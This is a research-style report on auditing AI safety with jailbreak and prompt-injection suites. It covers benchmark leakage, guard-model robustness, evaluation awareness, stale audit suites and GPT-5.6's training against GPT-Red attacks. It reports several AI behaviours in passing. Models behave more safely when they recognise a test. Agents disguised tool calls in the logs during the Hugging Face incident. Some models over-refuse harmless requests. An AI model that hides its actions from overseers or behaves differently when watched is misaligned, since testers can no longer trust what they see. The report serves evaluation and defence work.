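A model can also have a low attack success rate on fresh prompts because it refuses too much. *PsychoSafe* reports that giving the untrained model a written instruction raised refusals of unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5%, but also raised refusals of harmless ones from 13.2% to 24.0%. A held-out set should therefore include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

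### Measured leakage in tests of ability

The best measurements of leakage come from tests of ability. In November 2026, Qin and colleagues tested four publicly available base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing after it had answered. A base model normally continues with more questions in the same format, and the researchers checked whether these were real questions from the benchmark.

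A test item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer. Differences in capitalisation and spacing did not matter, but paraphrases did not count, and neither did anything the model had been shown in its input. After solving one programming problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four problems in the test in order, with their reference solutions and a spelling mistake from the original.

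| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (advanced science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The highest figures all come from one model, so they do not represent the whole industry. They are still very strong evidence about that model, because it is very unlikely to have produced so many complete questions and answers by chance.

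The strict matching rule can produce both false positives and false negatives. Each of the four models reproduced 12.6% to 14.4% of WinoGrande, a benchmark made of paired sentences that differ by one word. A model that sees one sentence can guess the other, so Qin and colleagues do not count these matches as evidence of a leak. ERNIE reproduced only 6.1% of HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, even though it had clearly seen the problems. The reference solutions probably differ enough to prevent a match.

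Qin and colleagues also recalculated each model's score with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. The adjusted score is a cautious lower limit, since a model might have solved many of the leaked items anyway. On HumanEval, ERNIE's score fell from 100% to 3.7%, but 3.7% is just the share of problems that had not leaked, so it is almost no guide to how well the model can program.

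### The missing measurement for safety suites

None of the 20 benchmarks is a safety suite, and nobody seems to have published the same measurement for HarmBench, AdvBench or JailbreakBench. The method would also be less informative for these suites. Developers reuse public attack sets in safety training, which base models have not yet had, so a clean result on a base model would not rule out leakage at that stage. After safety training, a model might refuse to write out a harmful request even if it had memorized the wording. Many suites also have no single reference answer, so testers could check only whether the model reproduces the request, and it might reproduce short, formulaic requests by chance.

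The closest thing to a leakage test on safety prompts is a study of guard models, which screen messages for harmful content. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The other models for which Young gives both figures also did worse on the new prompts.

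Part of this drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the new ones, so a guard that let nearly everything through would score much better on the public set. Young's totals allow an estimate of the results for harmful prompts alone, assuming each guard treated the ten harmless new prompts as it treated harmless prompts in general.

| Guard model | All prompts, public | All prompts, new | Harmful only, public (estimate) | Harmful only, new (estimate) |
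|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

On harmful prompts, most of LlamaGuard's apparent drop disappears, but the large drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard remain. Those two guards may have been trained on the public prompts or very similar ones. However, the new prompts also differed in style. Many presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research, partly because Young wanted to test whether such framing would work. Young acknowledges that this difference could explain the gap and that the gap does not prove contamination. A random split of prompts written at the same time would have separated the two explanations.

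Other researchers have used release dates to rule out contamination. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) does this for three prompt-injection suites, which came out after the stated training cutoffs of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company can add newer material in later stages of training. The version of GPT-4o in the study dates from August 2024, so it could not have been trained on the suite first released that October. But AgentDojo and InjecAgent were already public by August, and GPT-4o's stated cutoff of October 2023 does not show that later training excluded them.

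### Overlap searches, marker strings and encryption

A developer can search its own training data for runs of words that also appear in a suite, much as Perez and colleagues did with a chatbot's replies. The *PsychoSafe* case shows that such searches can catch accidental reuse before it affects a result. They take little compute and are easy to repeat, but they miss paraphrases and translations, and outside auditors cannot run them on a closed model's data. Comparing embeddings can find reworded prompts, but the developer then has to decide how much similarity indicates a leak, since two requests for the same harmful information may be close in meaning even if neither came from the other.

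A marker string, often called a canary, is a unique sequence of characters that testers put in every file of a suite. Developers can drop any document that contains it from their training data, and testers can check whether a finished model can reproduce it. Both uses require the marker to stay with the prompts, but someone who copies 200 prompts into a new dataset will probably leave it out, and so will a generator that rewrites them. A model that reproduces the marker has almost certainly trained on a page that contained it, though that page might have discussed the suite without including any prompts. A model can also train on the suite and still fail to reproduce the marker.

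Testers can also encrypt a suite before publishing it, so that a crawler collects only unreadable text. Angulo and colleagues recommend combining this with a licence that forbids redistributing derivatives. Encryption would have kept the JailbreakBench responses out of ordinary web crawls with little effort. It no longer protects the prompts once a tester decrypts them and sends them to a model, and an agent that can run code could decrypt the files if the key were published next to them.

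Each of these methods can provide good evidence of a leak but not of its absence. Qin and colleagues say the same of their own test, in which a result of zero means only that the model wrote out no matching items.

Leaks during an agent's test are easier to investigate because the evidence is in logs the testers already hold, but those logs are not always reliable. The independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts it examined contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately disguised. Testers also need records that the agent cannot alter, such as network traffic logged outside its environment.

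### Models that recognise a test

A model can also learn about tests without seeing their prompts, because its training text includes papers, blog posts and code that describe how researchers evaluate language models. If the model recognises that it is being tested (which researchers call "evaluation awareness"), it may behave more safely than it would with a real user.

According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Needham and colleagues (2025) found that models can often tell when someone is testing them, and a second 2025 study found that larger models do this better. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of each of six models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. This shows that the models represent a difference between the two kinds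 of prompt, but not that they act on it.

*Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026) provides the most direct link to training data. The researchers trained models from three families on about 106 million tokens of synthetic documents that described seven typical features of evaluations, and the models then scored safer on safety benchmarks. Keeping test prompts secret would not prevent this effect, because general knowledge of what tests look like was enough to produce it.

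Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, repeatedly describe models suspecting that they are being tested. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned the possibility of a test significantly more often than earlier models, and Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness but did not always put its suspicion into words. Anthropic reports "some concerning hints" of the same kind for Claude Opus 4.8. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that internal measurements suggested a suspicion of being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behaviour tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

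It is less clear how much this recognition changes behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) is a benchmark in which models control simulated robots. In its single-message tests of hazardous tasks, the visible reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of cases. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the cases where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not. However, the more obviously dangerous tasks may have caused both the suspicion and the caution. In one case, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct response, then carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

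Researchers can test for a causal effect by directly changing the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, according to the system card as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from an operator, while other results changed little. This could mean that the model is less safe in ordinary use than in tests. Anthropic also suggests that wondering about a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the model would also do this with real attackers, and suppressing the signals would have removed a useful defence.

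Other experiments found smaller or inconsistent effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing a model's statements about being tested had little effect on its answers, and another in which changing the model's internal awareness shifted its behaviour in different directions for different models. Models therefore seem to commonly recognise tests, but testers cannot correct for this with a single adjustment.

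A held-out set does not reveal when a model is recognising prompts as tests. If it recognises both published and unpublished prompts this way, attacks will rarely succeed with either, and the similar results will look like evidence that its learning carries over to new prompts. Testers need to run the same attacks in an obvious test and in a setting that closely resembles real use, then compare the results.

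Generated prompts may be especially easy to recognise, because a trained generator can settle on one opening phrase, as Tava's did. A model trained on such attacks could learn to refuse any prompt with that opening, and testing it with more prompts from the same generator would not show whether it had learned anything else.

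## How audit suites go stale and how they are renewed

An audit suite can lose its value even if none of its prompts leak. The prompts stay the same while attackers adopt new methods, products take in new kinds of input, and developers train models against the kinds of attack the suite contains. The attack success rate on a stale suite usually falls, which looks like an improvement in safety.

New inputs are the easiest of these changes to see. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a browser agent that reads web pages and clicks and types on the user's behalf, which makes it a more valuable target for attackers. A suite written for a chatbot contains no hostile web pages, so the agent would get the same score whether or not it followed the instructions in such pages.

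Training can make a suite stale even when the product stays the same. A model can learn the surface features of known attacks, such as a certain style of role play, and refuse any prompt that has them. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that such a model may refuse even harmless prompts with these features. It would do well on a suite of familiar attacks but could still fail when an attacker made the same request in an unfamiliar way.

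### How jailbreaks changed during 2023

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measures how attackers' methods shift. It tests detectors, programs that screen prompts before a chatbot answers, on about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023.

Most of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted reusable attacks and voted on them. The researchers recovered 76 different attacks from 188 archived copies of the site, then simulated ten uses a day, choosing an attack at random for each. Half the time, the choice favoured attacks with more votes, to imitate a beginner looking for something well known, and half the time it favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate a user who followed the latest methods. About 900 more jailbreaks came from forums and other sites.

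A detector trained on the first month of data initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5%. An audit suite assembled in that first month would have contained the same early attacks, so the miss rate measured on it would probably have stayed near 0.2% while the real rate rose.

Regular retraining prevented most of this decline. With the detectors set to flag 0.1% of harmless requests, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while detectors retrained every week caught 99.7%, whether they used human labels or their own. Self-labeling worked because the attacks changed slowly enough for each week's detector to label the next week's prompts correctly. It worked less well when the researchers started with one week of human labels instead of a month.

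Retraining did not prepare the detector for attacks of a different kind. Piet and colleagues tested it on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated methods that were absent from the data. It caught 14% of the GCG attacks that produced harmful answers and 10% of the AutoDAN attacks that did. A suite that testers renew only by rewording its existing prompts would have the same weakness, because it could keep up with gradual changes and still contain no attacks from a new family.

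The study is good evidence that a fixed set of attacks loses value within months, but the exact rate may not apply to current attacks. The data covers only single-message, reusable jailbreaks written by people, and votes are a rough substitute for actual use. Most of the prompts came from only 76 attacks, so one popular attack that the detector missed could account for much of the rise. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. Attackers trying to evade it would probably have changed their methods faster.

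### GPT-5.6 after training on GPT‑Red's attacks

Training can make a test obsolete even faster. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores out of 100% on two tests of known prompt injections. The first hides attacks in data from connected services. The second uses stronger versions against web search and function calling, in which a model operates other software.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
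|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected services | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Search and function calling | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | Not reported | 91.0% |

The first test can no longer show whether a new model is better than GPT-5.5, but the second shows that GPT-5.6 Sol can still improve. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers updated versions released in August, includes only the first test in its results table for prompt injection, and the score is again 100%.

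OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on prompt injections from GPT‑Red. GPT-5.6 Sol then failed on only 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attacker writes as the user and tries to override the operator's instructions. According to the system card, OpenAI divides successful attacks by queries to the target, so GPT‑Red's unsuccessful drafts lower the rate.

The order of training also favoured GPT-5.6. GPT‑Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT‑Red's attacks. GPT‑Red could still revise an attack after seeing GPT-5.6's response, but an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might find weaknesses that GPT‑Red never learned to find. OpenAI reports that training its attackers further has turned up new threats that can break existing models.

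The 0.05% is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT‑Red, but it cannot show that GPT-5.6 is safe from a different attacker, which may use strategies missing from the training data. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on several kinds of held-out material to find out how far the training carried over.

| Test | What OpenAI held out | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks | The more successful half of a set of GPT‑Red's attacks | Resisted over 50% to 89% (range for the first three tests) |
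| New datasets | One dataset from each area, such as web search | Same range |
| New area | All agentic coding tasks | Same range |
| New attacks by GPT‑Red | The scenarios from Gray Swan's 2025 competition | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Stored human attacks | Attacks that people wrote for the 2025 competition | Resisted all, apart from one misgraded case |

For the first test, OpenAI measured how often each attack worked against a defending model, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and tested it on the stronger half. Across the first three tests, between 11% and almost 50% of attacks succeeded. Some of these successes may be errors in labeling or scoring, which OpenAI says can keep any model from scoring 100%.

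These rates are much higher than 0.05%, partly because some of the tests use attacks chosen for their strength. Neither figure is an estimate of the risk to an ordinary user. The held-out tests show that some of what GPT-5.6 learned carries over to unfamiliar tasks and stronger attacks, but the model still doesn't resist attacks reliably in these tests. The tests are less informative about unfamiliar attackers because many of the attacks still came from GPT‑Red.

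GPT-5.6's perfect score mainly shows that the 2025 human attacks no longer work. These attacks came from a different source, but people wrote them for the models available in late 2025 and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. As the comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks showed, a model can resist every prompt on a list and still fail once an attacker adapts to its responses. GPT‑Red's new attacks in the same competition's scenarios succeeded less than 4% of the time, and any success would be a failure that the stored human attacks did not reveal.

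GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on a test built from multi-turn jailbreaks that OpenAI's own red teamers had developed. This suggests that the gains against prompt injection did not carry over to jailbreaks, which made up less of GPT‑Red's training. OpenAI calls the results directional because it is still changing the test.

Schneier on Security quoted a 3.1% success rate per try for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 60 times OpenAI's 0.05%. Both results can be correct, because the attacks and the ways of counting them differ. An attacker trained separately against GPT-5.6 would provide stronger evidence, as would a new competition in which skilled people could adapt their attacks to it.

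### Ways to renew a suite

One way to renew a suite is to generate new prompts and keep those that work on current models. Maple and colleagues cite Jailbreak Distillation, a 2025 method that regenerates a benchmark's prompts so that a model cannot do well just by training on an earlier set.

Testers can bias a comparison between models if they use one of those models to select the prompts. Suppose they generate 1,000 attacks, of which 100 break model A, 100 break model B and 40 break both. The models are equally vulnerable to the full set, but if the testers keep only the 100 attacks that broke A, the new suite will have a 100% success rate against A and 40% against B. They can avoid this bias by selecting prompts on models they don't plan to compare.

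New prompts can also come from attacks that people use on real systems. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks from difficult conversations with its products after models began to score near the maximum on its older tests. It chose cases that its existing models handled poorly, so the failure rates are higher than in normal use. This choice also slightly favours new models, because some of the old models' failures were probably chance and an equally good new model would be unlikely to repeat all of them.

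OpenAI also replays past conversations to estimate how often a model will fail in ordinary use. It randomly samples conversations from ChatGPT users who allow this use of their data, replaces the last reply with one from the new model, and has a program label the result. OpenAI predicted about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol. When it compared such predictions for GPT-5.5 with actual use, the median error was a factor of 1.2. This method can keep a test close to current use, but it cannot show how attackers will respond to a model they have not yet tried.

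Piet and colleagues designed a way to find new jailbreaks in such traffic. Their system first looks for prompts that received a harmful answer. A language model then separates the reusable part of each prompt from the harmful request, and the system combines the reusable part with ten other requests, each for a different kind of harm. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system flags the prompt as a jailbreak.

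This system caught 79% of harmful GCG attacks and 51% of harmful AutoDAN attacks, far more than the retrained detector. It also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, or 10,000 in every million, so people would have to check what it flags before adding it to a suite. Only the company that runs a chatbot can monitor its traffic this way. Outside auditors have to rely on public sources, such as forums and competitions, or on attacks that companies share.

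People can also discover a new attack and use a generator to produce hundreds of variations, but these still represent one idea. Testers should put all the variations in either the training set or the held-out set. Otherwise, the model could train on 50 versions of an attack, and testers could mistake its resistance to the fifty-first for resistance to a new attack.

The last part of renewal is to retire prompts that every model handles correctly. Suppose all current models refuse 950 of a suite's 1,000 prompts, and the other 50 succeed 30% of the time against one model and 20% against another. Testers would record about 15 successes against the first model and 10 against the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If they replaced the 950 with prompts as hard as the other 50, they would expect about 300 successes against 200, a clear difference from the same number of prompts.

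Retired prompts are still worth running occasionally, because a later version of a model may do worse on them. In OpenAI's test of hateful content, three successive versions of its standard ChatGPT model scored 100%, but the next scored 96.5%. The drop may be chance, since the published scores are consistent with a test of only 57 prompts, two of which the last version failed. But if OpenAI had deleted the test after the third perfect score, it would have had no reason to check whether the model had become worse.

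### The MLCommons benchmark as a worked example

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 shows how these choices work in combination. MLCommons is a consortium of companies and universities that publishes AI benchmarks. Maple and colleagues tested eight openly available models, using single-message text attacks that covered 11 categories of harm.

They first sent each model 264 harmful requests in plain form, then sent the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks. The main result is the Resilience Gap:

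Resilience Gap = (safe responses to plain requests, %) − (safe responses under attack, %)

Measuring both rates separates the effect of the attack from failures that would have happened anyway. A model that answers 15% of plain requests unsafely and 17% under attack has the same problem with or without a jailbreak. The table shows results for some categories, averaged over all eight models.

| Category | Unsafe responses, plain | Unsafe responses, attacked | Resilience Gap |
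|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 points |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |
| All 11 categories | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 points |

The models were best at refusing plain requests about violent crimes and weapons, and attacks made the most difference there. A test that used only plain requests would have missed this. But each category's baseline comes from only 24 requests sent to eight models, so the 1.56% for violent crimes is three of 192 responses.

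The requests came from about 12,000 public prompts in an existing MLCommons safety test. The researchers ran these prompts on 12 models and kept those that at least two models answered unsafely. They ranked the remaining prompts by how many models responded safely, kept the top 75 in each category, and had two people choose 24 that were clear and easy to rewrite. This selects requests that most models refuse but some answer harmfully, so attacks have room to increase unsafe responses. Because of this selection, the results do not estimate how models respond to harmful requests in general.

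The attacks in the MLCommons benchmark came from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. The researchers chose at least one from each of eight categories in their taxonomy, for a total of 12, but excluded one from the results because the judge could not score it properly. Role play and templates were the most effective category, with 35.7% of responses unsafe, followed by attacks that put the request inside a structured format, at 32.8%. Since the benchmark uses only known kinds of attack, a model could do well on it and still be vulnerable to a new kind.

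The age of the attacks may already affect the results. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models but only 7.57 overall, so the five larger models must have averaged close to zero. Three of those five produced fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or that the judge may have misread their answers.

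The way the researchers tuned the attacks may also be a reason. They chose the settings that worked best on three development models, including Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Two of the three smaller models in the final test were from the Gemma and Qwen families, and one was the same version of Qwen used for development. An attack generator had also used that model, so testing it broke the benchmark's rule against testing models that had helped create the attacks. The researchers discovered this after the test and kept the result, but warned that it may make the model look more vulnerable than it is.

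The judge is a group of language models that first checks for a refusal and decodes any disguised text. It then scores the response from 0 to 2 on two scales: whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and whether it gives useful help with it. In most categories, a 2 on either scale counts as unsafe, so the judge can flag an answer that condemns a crime but explains how to commit it.

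The researchers compared the judge's labels with human labels for 859 responses. Nine people labelled the first 40 and agreed closely on the final verdicts, and one person labelled the rest. The judge misclassified 16.4% of the unsafe responses as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe.

These error rates cannot apply to the benchmark as a whole. A judge that wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses, and correctly flagged most unsafe ones, would flag at least 37.9% of all responses, but the reported unsafe rate under attack is 18.65%. The labelled sample was probably harder to judge than the full set, which may have contained more plain refusals. Readers therefore cannot use the published error rates to correct the results, but they could use rates measured on a random sample of the benchmark's own responses, labelled by people.

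Maple and colleagues publish MLCommons's general method but withhold the details that would help attackers or let developers train their models for the test.

| Public | Available only to approved reviewers |
|---|---|
| Kinds of attack and their average success rates | The specific attacks, their code and the finished prompts |
| Scoring rules and the judge's error rates | The models, instructions and thresholds that make up the judge |
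| Each model's overall grade and Resilience Gap | Each model's results by category of harm or attack |

MLCommons limited the first version of the suite to openly available models, partly because a company that runs a closed model could keep the prompts after a test. This protects the suite but leaves out closed commercial models such as GPT-5.6, which MLCommons plans to add later. The plain requests are still public, but the next version will take them from a private set.

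### Private suites and independent checks

An audit suite stays useful for longer if it is kept secret. Maple and colleagues cite BenchRisk, a 2025 study which found that most public benchmarks have almost no lasting value. Developers can train a model on published prompts and tune its answers to satisfy a published judge. Publishing an attack that works on an openly available model is also dangerous, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

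When a suite is private, outsiders cannot find the testers' mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues could read the requests they examined, so they could show that many supposedly harmful ones did not clearly break OpenAI's rules. If the same error occurred in a private suite, readers would see only the success rate. MLCommons gives approved auditors and researchers access to its records, and one of its member organisations has reviewed the attacks. That review is much better than none, but a reviewer from outside the consortium would be more independent.

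Testers can reduce the conflict by publishing prompts when they retire them, though attacks that remain dangerous should stay private. Outsiders could then check the quality of the retired edition while the current one stayed private. Testers could also publish a digital fingerprint of the current edition, a short code computed from its files. The code would not reveal the prompts, but an auditor who later saw them could confirm that nobody had changed them after the test.

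### New prompts and comparisons over time

Changing a suite makes its scores harder to compare from one edition to the next. The average Resilience Gap fell from 19.8 points in an earlier version of the MLCommons benchmark to 7.57 in version 1.0. The models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed, so the drop does not show that models became safer. In version 1.0, the smaller models alone averaged about 21 points, close to the earlier result.

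Testers can make editions comparable by running some of the same models on both. Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time against an old model on the first edition and 20% of the time against a new model on the second. If the old model's rate on the second edition is 35%, the new attacks are stronger, and the new model resists them better than the old one does, even though both models first scored 20%.

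OpenAI does something similar by reporting results for several earlier models alongside each new one. It warns readers not to compare scores from different system cards, since its policies, scoring and test data change. However, the results for earlier models come from their latest versions, which may differ from the ones OpenAI first tested. A saved copy of an openly available model is a better reference because nobody can update or withdraw it. MLCommons selected ten models for its benchmark but lost two when the company hosting them changed its service.

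Testers can also keep some prompts unchanged between editions. If a new model does better on the unchanged prompts but not on the new ones, it may have learned the old suite instead of becoming more resistant. The unchanged prompts should stay private for as long as testers use them, because they have more chances to leak than the rest. Testers should also change the judge and the prompts separately, or score some old responses with the new judge, so they can tell which change affected the results.

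### What a report should state

A success rate is hard to interpret unless readers know how testers produced it. A report on generated adversarial prompts should include at least six items.

| Item | What to state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Its name, version and instructions, and the models it trained against | A result may apply only to attackers like this one |
| Seeds | Where the starting prompts came from, and how testers selected them | Selection can favour one model or leave out families of attack |
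| Date | When testers wrote the prompts and ran the test, and the exact version of the target | Old attacks may fail against a model that new ones can break |
| Budget | Tries per goal, computing time and hours of human work, and whether drafts count as tries | More tries raise the success rate per goal, and counting drafts lowers the rate per try |
| Judge | Its version, its definition of success, and its error rates on a sample from the same test | Errors in either direction can change the result |
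| Known exposure | Any training on these prompts, on similar ones or on attacks from the same generator, and who has had access to the suite | A low rate may reflect familiarity with the test |

Testers can report all of these items even for a private suite, because none requires publishing a working attack. Known exposure is usually the hardest to establish, because an outside auditor cannot inspect a company's training data. The auditor should ask the developer, report the answer as the developer's claim, and write "unknown" if there is no answer.
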